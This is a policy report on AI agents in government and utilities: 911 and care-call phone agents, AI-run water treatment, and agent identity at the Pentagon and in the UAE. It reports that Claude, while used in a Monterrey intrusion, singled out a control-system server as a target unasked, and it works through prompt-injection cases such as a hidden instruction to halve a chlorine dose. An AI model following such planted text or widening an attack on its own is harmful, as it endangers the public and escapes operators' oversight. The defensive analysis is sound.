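| Deployment | What the agent can do besides talk | What a liar on the line could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans 911 | Use the locations of live crashes; return a call to the queue | Learn that a crash is on record nearby |
| Norfolk non-emergency line | Look things up in approved documents; transfer the call | Hear anything in the documents; reach an employee under a pretext |
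| CareCall | Call registered people; remember what they said; flag problems to staff | Cause an unnecessary check or hide a real problem; hear a health detail meant for someone else |

Norfolk's agent cannot dispatch fire engines because the software around the model has no function for doing so. If a caller claimed to be the fire chief and ordered three engines to an address, the model might accept the claim and confirm the order, but no engine would move. This is an application of the principle of least privilege, and the restriction holds however persuasive the caller is.

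How well the limit protects information depends on what the agent can still reach. Norfolk's documents include staff knowledge as well as public web pages. If someone pasted in a door code or an employee's private number, a patient caller could probably get the agent to read it out. The city should therefore treat everything in the collection as public.

CareCall dials a registered number, but anyone in the home can pick up. A relative who neglects an old man could answer and say that he is eating well. If the agent asks about back pain the man mentioned last week, it could also reveal to a visitor something he had told only the agent. According to Kang and colleagues, the agent's memory excludes names, addresses and diagnoses, which limits what a stranger could learn from a leaked database. This protects the man less when someone in his home answers, because that person already knows who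 the agent is asking about.

Narrow permissions also do not prevent harm caused by what an agent says. The New Orleans agent cannot cancel an ambulance, but it can tell a person who needs one that it is fine to hang up. An agent that cannot summon help can still say that help is coming, and the listener may then stop looking for it. CareCall's developers knew of this danger and trained the agent to refuse requests it could not carry out, such as calling someone's daughter, but they still did not consider the problem fully under control. The fixed script in New Orleans guards against such false promises more reliably, but it limits the agent to a single scripted conversation.

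### When the agent can check identity, open a file or send help

New Orleans and Norfolk can skip identity checks because every caller is entitled to the same answers, but an agent that discusses benefits claims needs proof of who is calling. If it asks for a name and date of birth, a former husband who knows them can pass, and a persuasive caller might get the model to accept a wrong answer. A separate program can check identity more safely. It issues the agent an access token for one person's file only after the caller types in a code sent to that person's registered phone, so a caller who later manipulates the model can still reach only that file.

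Letting an agent change records adds another kind of risk, and some changes are much easier to undo than others. New Orleans plans to put an agent on its 311 line that gives information but cannot create service requests. It can still be useful, because about half of 311 calls are only for information. If the city later let the agent create requests, a false report could send a crew to a pothole that doesn't exist, which would be a nuisance. A caller who tricked an agent into changing the address on someone's benefits file could divert that person's letters, including the one confirming the change.

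Sending help is the hardest case because the agent can do harm by acting or by failing to act. Many CareCall users wanted it to call an ambulance in an emergency. Some had survived strokes and were afraid of dying alone. The developers refused because they did not trust the detection enough to promise, in a contract with a city, that it would never miss an emergency. False alarms were also a concern. In Seongnam, the 2020 version wrongly reported symptoms in 0.9% of cases, according to *CareCall* (2020), and it asked only yes-or-no questions. Spotting a stroke in open conversation is harder than asking about a fever, but even at the same rate, calling 30,000 people once a week would produce about 270 false alarms a week.

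The Korean province of Jeju chose a narrower design, giving older people who live alone a smart speaker that connects them to 119, the emergency number, when it recognises a phrase such as "save me" (Smart City Korea, 2024). The person who answers at 119 can presumably tell if a television drama set it off. The speaker cannot help someone who collapses without speaking, but a weekly phone call would probably miss that too.

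### Artificial voices and false officials

Callers to 911 and 311 in New Orleans are not explicitly told that they are speaking to an AI. The local newspaper described the voice as obviously not human, and the district does not plan to announce when the 311 agent starts work. Two Tulane computer scientists, Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, knew of no city policy on the matter. Mattei suspects that people are uneasy partly because the government chose the technology for them, but he sees real value in AI for tightly contained uses. According to El Comercio, Seattle used AI for more than two years to help dispatchers rank medical calls before the public heard about it.

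Saying "this is an automated assistant" takes about two seconds, which should ease operators' reasonable worry that a long announcement would waste time on an emergency line. It also lets a panicking caller know to answer simply and not to expect sympathy. The case for disclosure is stronger in care calls, where people form attachments. One user compared the questions from Naver's CareCall to those of a wife. Naver designed the agent to maintain its identity as an AI that calls people, and recipients in the pilot gave informed consent, but an agent undermines that disclosure if it then suggests going hiking together.

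US law is stricter about calls that an organisation places than about calls it answers. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* that callers who use these voices need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. They must also follow rules on identifying themselves and letting people opt out. An American city running a service like CareCall would probably need consent from each recipient. The act restricts whoever places a call, so the consent rule does not cover the agents in New Orleans and Norfolk, which only answer calls.

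Later in 2024 the FCC proposed that callers also disclose the use of AI during the call. The privacy group EPIC supported the proposal but noted that many artificial-voice calls, such as appointment reminders, carry little risk. The rule was still unsettled in 2026, according to *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* by CallSphere, a company that sells phone agents.

Cooley's *FCC* (2024) recounts that the FCC issued its ruling shortly after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice. The ruling gave state attorneys general new means to pursue such callers, but it does not help people who answer the phone to recognise one. Official AI agents may make this harder. A fraudster who imitates a president has to copy a particular voice, but one who imitates a municipal care service needs only a pleasant synthetic voice, because the real service uses one. The people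 on the service's list are mostly old, poor or alone, and are used to answering its personal questions.

For now the real calls are about sleep and meals, so a request for a bank account number should stand out. Naver says it wants to add notices about welfare benefits. These would help the many users who do not know what they can claim, but they would also make a fake call about a payment more believable. A municipality could reduce this risk by promising never to ask for money, passwords or account details in an automated call, and by publishing a number that people can ring back.

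### Who answers for a missed emergency

If the New Orleans agent turns away a caller who needed help, it is fairly clear that responsibility starts with the district, which chose the conditions and the script and whose director defends them in public. The recording would show what the caller heard. Carbyne might share the blame if the software failed to follow its rules.

Responsibility for CareCall is spread more widely. Naver's developers have said the product is not meant to send help, so the municipality is responsible for acting on alerts. In the Seoul pilot, the city hired 14 part-time workers through a social enterprise to monitor the dashboard. The workers Jo and colleagues interviewed each worked 16 hours a week and looked after 20 to 28 people. They could ring a user and write a report, but could not arrange a meal delivery or a trip to the doctor. In some other municipalities,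 the monitoring was done by welfare officers who could arrange such services, and they were able to enrol people in a meal programme after hearing them ask the agent for one.

Someone also has to work out why a call went unanswered. *Who is left behind?* (Choi, Khor and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,990 people in rural Jeongeup who had agreed to receive the calls, and found that 11.2% never answered one in three months. People with lower incomes or more physical limitations were more likely never to answer. Most of those who don't answer may simply dislike the service, but one of them could have fallen and need help. In most municipalities, officers get in touch after a certain number of missed calls.

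The service records missed calls and mentions of chest pain as dated entries on a dashboard, so a court or an ombudsman can ask who read them, whereas an office could previously say truthfully that it had not known. A municipality needs to decide in advance who reads the alerts, at what hours and how fast they must respond. It also needs to tell recipients repeatedly to dial 119 themselves in an emergency.

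## AI and the machinery of water plants and other public utilities

The telephone agents can mislead callers but have no control over machinery. At South Korea's state-owned water company, K-water, AI sets valves and the amount of chlorine in drinking water with little human involvement, and a few other utilities have automated single tasks. K-water's software calculates from sensor readings and contains no language model, so it is not an AI agent like those in Futian, and nobody can mislead it by hiding a sentence in a document. Utilities seem to use language models mostly for office work and analysis, and security agencies from seven countries advise against letting language models make decisions about physical safety.

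### From a sensor to the operator's screen

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In a water plant, a sensor might measure how much chlorine remains as the water leaves a tank. It sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small, sturdy computer near the machinery, which compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. A supervisory system, or SCADA, collects readings from the controllers and displays them in the control room. If an operator types in a new target, the system sends it to the controller, which adjusts the pump's speed.

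Engineers often number these layers from 0 to 5, using the Purdue model. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, controllers at level 1, and supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with email, billing and personnel files.

A wrong command at the lower levels is harder to undo than a wrong database entry. If the agent in the imaginary benefits office cuts a payment by mistake, the office can restore the figure and pay the difference, although the claimant may have struggled in the meantime. A utility cannot recall water that people have already drunk, and a burst pipe needs physical repair. Stopping the software is also harder. The benefits office can switch its agent off and leave the letters for a day, but a water plant needs some dose of chlorine every minute, so another system or a person has to take over at once.

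### Where nine security agencies would put AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, sets out where AI belongs in a water plant or other public utility. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles are voluntary.

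The agencies list typical uses of AI for each layer. Some controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect abnormal readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. In the supervisory layers, predictive models monitor for early signs of equipment failure and make recommendations to operators. The agencies mention language models and agents only at levels 4 and 5, where they typically work on data exported from the plant. The agencies therefore accept AI quite close to the physical equipment if it is trained for one narrow, numerical task.

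They are much more negative about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their stated reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator may act on it. Elsewhere they mention that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same output, and that the reasons for an output are hard to reconstruct. They also list prompt injection among the security risks. By "safety" they mean physical safety, and their examples include systems that deliver chemicals. The warning therefore seems to cover setting a chlorine dose, but mostly not timing a routine overhaul.

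*Making waves beyond adoption of foundation models* (2025), a paper on wastewater plants, says AI agents could in future coordinate operations, diagnosing faults and balancing the use of energy, chemicals and staff. It also concludes that fabricated answers and weak knowledge of the field still limit their reliability.

For AI of any kind, CISA and its partners recommend a one-way flow of data, in which the plant pushes its readings to the AI system and gives it no standing connection back in. If a utility applies this strictly, an AI system outside the plant can calculate a dose, but a person has to enter it. A model that runs inside the plant's network could still control a pump. There, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points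 where a person steps in.

Every process AI runs should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation, and the utility should decide beforehand how bad the AI's output has to get before that happens. This only works if staff can still run the equipment, so the agencies recommend training them to check AI output against other instruments and their own senses.

Some control devices now come with AI built in, and the AI may need an internet connection to work, so a utility could acquire AI simply by replacing a broken device. The agencies want contracts to require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. The operator should control whether AI features are on. Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine, so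 that an agent's decision does not appear under a caseworker's name.

### One chlorine dose, three arrangements

Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much wastes money and can make water unfit to drink. The right dose is hard to calculate because chlorine reacts with other substances in the water, and the result appears only after a delay. At the Nansemond wastewater plant in Virginia, the delay is about 30 minutes. Black & Veatch's *A Hybrid Intelligent Control System to Optimize Chlorination Processes* (2024), which the engineering firm wrote with the plant's owner, uses this formula for the chlorine that remains after a time *t*:

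C(t) = C₀ · x · e^(−k₁t) + C₀ · (1 − x) · e^(−k₂t)

C₀ is the starting chlorine concentration. A share *x* of the chlorine disappears at the rate k₁ and the rest at the rate k₂, because some reactions are fast and others slow. The engineers refitted *x* and both rates every day to the previous two weeks of data, but the formula's results still differed from the measured concentration by an average of 1.21 milligrams per litre (mg/L). They then trained other models to predict the formula's error in the starting concentration, and the best was off by an average of 0.33 mg/L. That model has the same basic design as ChatGPT, but it learned from chlorine measurements instead of text and cannot take written instructions.

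Suppose a drinking water plant with the same delay uses a language-model agent instead. The agent reads the sensors and maintenance reports and calculates a new chlorine dose every five minutes. The normal dose is 2.0 mg/L. Reactions in the water use up 1.5 mg/L, which leaves 0.5 mg/L to protect the water on its way to the taps. (These figures are invented.) One day the chlorine sensor sticks at 0.1 mg/L, and the agent responds by adding 0.4 mg/L to the dose every five minutes. On another day, a contractor's report contains a hidden instruction to halve the dose, and the agent follows it.

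| Arrangement | The sensor sticks at 0.1 mg/L | A hidden sentence says to halve the dose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only advises | The operator sees a proposal for 2.4 and can reject it | The operator sees a proposal for 1.0 and can reject it |
| A separate program enforces limits of 1.7 and 3.0 | The dose reaches 3.0 after 15 minutes and stays there | The dose falls to 1.7, which leaves 0.2 |
| The agent controls the pump directly | The dose reaches 6.8 after an hour, unless the pump hits its maximum first | The dose falls to 1.0, which leaves no chlorine |

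When the agent controls the dose directly, the delay makes the overdose worse, because the agent has raised the dose six more times by the time the first overdosed water leaves the tank. Operators would see only the stuck sensor's reading of 0.1, which suggests that the water needs even more chlorine. Either a worn part or an attacker could cause such a reading. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists sensor tampering among the disruptions that American organisations reported after recent attacks on critical infrastructure.

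The program that enforces the limits only compares two numbers, so a hidden sentence cannot change how it works. Its weakness is that it restricts the dose and not the amount of chlorine left in the water. After a storm, dirtier water might use up 2.4 mg/L, and then the permitted minimum dose of 1.7 mg/L would leave no chlorine. The engineers could raise the upper limit to allow for storms, but that would also let an attacker set a higher dose on a dry day. A second, independent sensor would help, as would a limit on how fast the dose can change and an alarm whenever the agent reaches the minimum or maximum dose.

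Systems that only advise operators are the safest arrangement in theory, and several American plants use conventional machine learning this way. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, by two engineers at the firm Jacobs, describes a plant in Pima County, Arizona, that cut its use of disinfection chemicals by 49% without breaching its permit. Operators there follow the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. In Wilmington, Delaware, the software sends operators eight recommendations a day, and the expected savings are about $250,000 a year.

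The advice in Pima County seems good, judging by its record, but operators who accept nearly all of it get little practice in refusing it. In Wilmington, laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days, so an operator cannot quickly check whether a lower dose was enough. In the imaginary plant, most operators would probably question a sudden proposal to halve the dose, but they would be less likely to question a proposal for 1.8, followed by 1.7 the next week and 1.6 the week after. An attacker who could influence the agent repeatedly would therefore have good reason to lower the dose gradually.

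### Utilities that let AI issue commands

K-water's plant in Hwaseong is the clearest case of direct control. Sensors send readings to the supervisory system, a model calculates the best settings, and the AI operates the equipment, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation (Shin, 2025), adds that the models recalculate every one to five minutes. They control eight processes, including the inlet valves, chlorine, ozone and filters. To set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump and sink, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as water after heavy rain or with too much algae, and applies a model for that type.

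Outside visitors describe the plant similarly. Tokyo's waterworks visited in October 2024, and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025) records that human involvement in chemical dosing is "minimal". Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) also visited and report that AI runs the major treatment processes.

The practical case for direct control is speed. Shin says that operators took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality because they first had to test the water and consult reference tables. The models respond in real time. K-water spent $34.6 million on the pilot and the expansion and reports savings of about $6.7 million a year, so the investment should pay off in a little over five years. The saving in chemicals is less certain. K-water reports about 4%, but the World Economic Forum's award citation, quoted in Aquatech's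 *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*, gives 19%. The two figures may use different baselines.

K-water counts 43 plants in the programme, though it is less clear how many run all eight processes without an operator. Most of the models are well-established types, such as random forests, which combine many simple decision rules learned from past data. The models accept only numbers, so prompt injection does not work on them, but a false sensor reading can still produce a wrong dose.

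Other examples are narrower. In May 2025, Daejeon, also in South Korea, began full operation of an AI system that doses coagulant automatically at one plant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The equipment maker Rockwell Automation describes a water agency where AI on a plant controller adjusts the air supply to wastewater tanks without staff intervention, and says this cut airflow by up to 31%. Busan is planning an autonomously operated plant for 2029.

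The known uses of language models at utilities are further from the machinery. Nearly 70% of employees at DC Water, the utility in Washington, use AI tools, including agents, for administrative work and summaries, according to AWWA's *An AI series* (2026). Shenzhen's water utility has an agent that combines DeepSeek with data from 3.5 million smart meters. *Deep Water Brain-Cloud* (2026), the utility's presentation, lists leak analysis and work orders among the agent's functions. Work orders still rely on a crew to do the physical work. The presentation also lists "pressure balancing", which could mean that the agent moves valves or only recommends moving them.

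There is no public evidence that any of these utilities lets a language model issue machine commands. That could change at K-water, which has agreed with OpenAI to explore using a language model for water management. The possible projects include a template for an AI-run purification plant that other countries could adopt, but the plans are not final. If a language model did start to influence the doses, written instructions could affect the plants, which they cannot do now.

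It should be fairly easy to decide who is responsible for a bad dose at Hwaseong, because K-water developed the system, owns it and supplies the water. CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety, but that principle does not specify which humans. It would be unfair to blame the team of four operators on duty for a dose that nobody asked them to approve. Responsibility would be harder to assign in a city that bought the technology. K-water has transferred 25 of its technologies to seven private companies, so the supplier, the city and K-water could each blame the others unless the contract specifies who sets the limits and who monitors them.

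### Two attacks, and the return to manual operation

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, using commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, for much of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, reports that Claude identified a server linking the office network to the control systems as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for one. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

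The attacks that began in the United States in late July reached the machinery and cut operators off from their controllers. They targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days, and Michigan later reported nine more. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) counted at least seven affected states by 30 July, and Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* later put the number at a dozen or more. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported that some utilities lost pressure or had flooding, and that some told residents to boil their water. The precaution made sense because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when the pressure drops.

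The Monterrey attacker used AI as a tool, and the American attackers went directly to the controllers, so neither attack hijacked a utility's own AI agent. But a hijacked agent with access to the same controllers could cause the same loss of pressure. Even without that access, a hijacked office agent might find the same kind of server the Monterrey attacker found, because the agencies' list puts language models on the business network, where that attacker was. The harm would then depend on how well the utility had separated its office network from the plant's.

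The damage from the cyberattacks in Minnesota depended heavily on whether staff could run the systems by hand. Braham lost its well and treatment plant until operators restored service. Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their systems running manually, and officials in all four places said the drinking water remained safe, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. The FBI also lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly a utility was affected.

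A cyberattack can force a water plant to operate manually for more than a few hours. In March 2026, ransomware disabled the supervisory system in Minot, North Dakota, which supplies about 80,000 people. National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that staff read gauges by hand for 16 hours and that the city needed more than two weeks to set up a new server. Water supply and quality were unaffected.

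It is uncertain whether a plant like Hwaseong would manage as well. Its staff would have to take over eight processes that software normally adjusts every few minutes, and they have less recent practice the better the software works. The FBI advises utilities to practise manual operation regularly. Drills at a plant that relies on AI should include a day when the incoming water is hard to treat, because choosing a new chemical dose after a storm takes more skill than keeping the previous day's.

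Staff also have to notice that something is wrong. The Minnesota operators could easily tell because they had lost control of their equipment. In related attacks on American infrastructure, intruders altered the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so the equipment became unsafe without warning, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Fixed limits on a chlorine dose would fail in the same way if an intruder or a hijacked agent could rewrite them. Many controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to their program, and the FBI recommends leaving it locked except during updates. Someone still has to test a water sample by hand to catch a false reading on the screen.

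## Agents in very large numbers: the Pentagon and the United Arab Emirates

Staff at the US Department of Defense have built several hundred thousand agents for themselves since March 2026, so the department would find it much harder to list them all than a water company would to list the AI systems that set its chemical doses. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to move half of its federal government's work to agents by April 2028, on a platform that its ministries will share. With so many agents, a government can lose track of which ones exist and whose permissions they use, and then it cannot reliably switch off one that misbehaves.

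### The Pentagon's half a million agents

GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

By early February, 1.1 million people had used the site at least once, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026), put the number at over 1.6 million on 23 June. By the end of August it was over 1.7 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. In September a senior official reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Unless the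 official counted differently, roughly 300,000 people used the site for the first time that month, perhaps because ChatGPT had been added.

Staff have been able to build agents since 10 March 2026, when Google added a tool called Agent Designer. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) explains that a user describes a task in ordinary language and the tool builds the agent, with no programming. By mid-April staff had built 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). CDAO's June announcement refers to "hundreds of thousands". The highest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. According to the same page, staff built more than 40,000 agents in the first week, although the head of CDAO had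 expected only a handful.

These totals are a poor guide to how much people use the agents. In April the Pentagon counted about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is fewer than two per agent, and a popular agent can account for thousands, so the typical agent probably went unused in most weeks. An unused agent may still have whatever access its builder gave it.

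Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference in April that staff were also encouraged and "pressurized" to use the site, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The department had lost people through a resignation programme, and the war with Iran had added work. Glassman described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman does not expect "cold, hard metrics" for the overall gains. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a more specific figure for one cyber task, which an agent cut from 100 hours to 15. Specialists built that agent with the soldiers who needed it, so it is weak evidence about agents that office staff build alone.

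### What these agents may open

The agents work on unclassified networks. Their authorisation, Impact Level 5, is the highest for sensitive information that is not classified, so they should have no access to secret war plans. They can still use much that the Pentagon does not publish. According to *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (its name since 2025), they can carry out multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and turn restricted images into memos. In June, CDAO also moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto GenAI.mil.

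In most of the published examples, agents draft reports on lessons learned, notes for meetings and nominations for awards, and a person is supposed to review each draft. Many of these agents may be little more than saved instructions with some files attached. If hijacked, an agent of that kind could mislead its user but could not pay anyone or change a record.

Sharing an agent makes it harder to tell who can see which records. Suppose a personnel clerk builds an agent that reads a folder of medical exemptions, then shares the agent with 30 colleagues. If it opens files with the clerk's permissions, any of those colleagues can use it to read records they could not open themselves. The agent is then a confused deputy, even without an attack. This problem does not arise if the agent uses the permissions of whoever is asking. The launch announcements mention sharing agents with teams but do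 not specify whose permissions apply.

An agent can also produce something more sensitive than anything it reads. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to public bodies for Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. A military organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Permissions on individual files do not prevent this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the problem among its open questions.

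One Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the Impact Level 5 authorisation shows the agents meet "rigorous security controls", and another praised a team that tests AI workflows. The authorisation is valuable, but it covers the environment in which the agents run, and a clerk can still attach the wrong folder. Most checks also have to be automatic, because inspecting half a million agents individually at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of one person's working time.

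Andrew Mapes, another senior official in CDAO, argues that moving slowly is no safer, because adversaries could overtake the United States. That is a serious argument for adopting agents early, but it does little to justify going without a list of them, because software can record agents as people build them.

### The Emirates: plans and running systems

The UAE's Cabinet announced its two-year target on 23 April 2026. According to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, ministries will introduce agents in phases, depending on assessments of performance and impact. Seven months later the Cabinet approved a strategy and the shared platform, FedAI, which is meant to give government bodies access to models and let them share what they build. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported the first 17 partners on 27 November. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates,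 has its own government and programme.

| Programme | Government | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of sectors, services and processes through agents | Federal | Target for April 2028 |
| FedAI, the shared platform | Federal | Approved on 25 November; first partners named |
| Mira, an assistant for government services | Federal | Approved; due in March 2027 |
| Common security oversight of more than 50 entities | Abu Dhabi | Under way in October |

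The federal part is therefore mostly a plan, and the published targets do not include a count of agents already at work. It is also unclear what would count towards the half. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the Emirates, says 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If AI-assisted services qualify, an office where a model drafts replies would count the same as one where an agent cancels licences.

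Some of the other targets are hard to interpret. One is to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. An office that already gets 95% of cases right cannot become 90% more accurate, though it could cut its errors by 90%. Another target is to run at least 90% of agents on secure government infrastructure. That would help keep data under the government's control, but as with Futian's "external network", where an agent runs does not limit what it may do there.

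Abu Dhabi's security work is further along. Its Department of Government Enablement is placing more than 50 public entities under common protections, including monitoring, audits, limits on what the models may do and the ability to shut them down. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs the department's cybersecurity operations, described these protections in Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). His statement that "we are securing all 50 entities" suggests the work is unfinished.

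Al Maskari worries less about an agent's own mistakes than about an attacker who gets it to transfer money or hand over financial records in a way that looks authorised. He also said people often build agents and then leave them to run, which is when serious problems start. The shutdown he describes would be the right response, but only works if the security team can tell which agent made the transfer.

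### Whose name is in the log

A government can tell its agents apart if each has an agent identity, meaning a separate, verifiable account. Suppose a supply clerk builds an agent that reads maintenance reports and orders spare parts, and one night it orders 400 tyres for a unit with 30 trucks. The investigators' findings will depend on how the agent got its access.

| How the agent gets access | What the log shows | How to stop the agent |
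|---|---|---|
| It uses Reyes's login | Reyes ordered 400 tyres | Lock Reyes out too |
| It shares a key with nine other agents | A holder of the parts key ordered 400 tyres | Cancel the key, which stops all ten |
| It has its own account | Agent 4127 ordered 400 tyres | Close that account |
| It has its own account and a token from Reyes | Agent 4127 ordered 400 tyres for Reyes, under a permission that ends at 03:00 | Cancel the token or close the account |

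Borrowing a login is quick, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that it has become common. The agent can then do everything Reyes can, including things that have nothing to do with spare parts. Her superiors could blame her for an order she never saw. She could also order the tyres herself and blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them had placed the order.

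A separate account identifies the agent but not the person it was working for, which matters if Reyes has shared it with colleagues. Delegation records both. It works roughly as follows:

1. Reyes signs in to a central identity service and authorises agent 4127 to order parts for her.
2. The service confirms that she may order parts herself and that it knows the agent.
3. It issues a token containing both identities, the permitted action, the one system that should accept it and an end time. A digital signature exposes any later alteration.
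4. The agent sends the token with its order, and the ordering system checks the signature and the limits before it accepts.

The main standard for this, OAuth 2.0, already lets people give one app access to their data in another without handing over a password. Ordinary OAuth permissions can be broad, such as "may order parts". NIST points to an extension that allows narrower ones, so the token could permit an order of up to 40 tyres for this unit only. The ordering system would then refuse the order for 400, whatever had led the model to place it. If agent 4127 passes part of the job to another agent, the second should receive a still narrower token that also identifies Reyes. Standards for such chains of delegation are still being developed.

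NIST warns that developers often give agents keys that stay valid for a long time and leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief could find them. A token that expires after an hour is much safer, but an agent that places one order a second could still place 3,600 orders in that time, so the permission also needs a limit on quantity or value.

A registry lists each agent and its owner, purpose and access. Suppose Reyes moves to another base. If the agent has its own account and nobody has recorded an owner, it may go on ordering tyres for years. With a registry, her move can prompt someone to choose a new owner or close the account. Booth and colleagues suggest using SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. Agents that run on people's own computers are harder to include, because staff can install them without telling anyone.

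Revocation means withdrawing access early. Closing agent 4127's account prevents it from getting new tokens, but a system that checks only the signature and the end time will accept an old token until it expires. To stop the agent sooner, either the identity service has to notify every system, or every system has to check with the service before each action. The second method is more reliable, but it delays each action, and no agent can act if the service fails.

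The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments filed with NIST, reports wide support for giving agents separate identities and narrow permissions, and for fast revocation. Some of the companies that commented sell identity services. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend a distinct identity for every agent, as Enterprise Security Tech reported.

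Even the best of the four logs cannot establish that Reyes wanted the tyres, only that agent 4127 ordered them for her under a valid permission. If a hidden sentence in a contractor's report caused the order, every entry would still be correct. Booth and colleagues therefore also want to track which prompts and documents an agent used. The log would then show that the agent opened the contractor's report at 02:13, a minute before the order. That would not prove that the report caused the order, but an investigator would know to read it first.

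### What followed the concept paper

Booth and colleagues invited comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The Pentagon introduced Agent Designer in the middle of that period, and by two weeks after it ended, staff had built more than 100,000 agents. NIST was still asking basic questions, such as how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to Reyes's agent, which only orders parts, but much harder to apply to a general assistant that might need a different folder every day.

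The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Most respondents preferred extending existing standards to creating entirely new ones for agents. The project had covered only agents inside organisations, but NIST widened it to include those that consumers use. This matters to public bodies because citizens may use their own agents to fill in forms, and an office has no control over how those agents identify themselves.

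*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should step in when the stakes rise, although NIST's August post warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and require a log that the agent cannot alter.

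NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. In November, NCCoE was still asking for comments on the project, and the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had no draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) An agency that deploys agents today therefore has sensible principles and several mature standards, but no tested NIST example.

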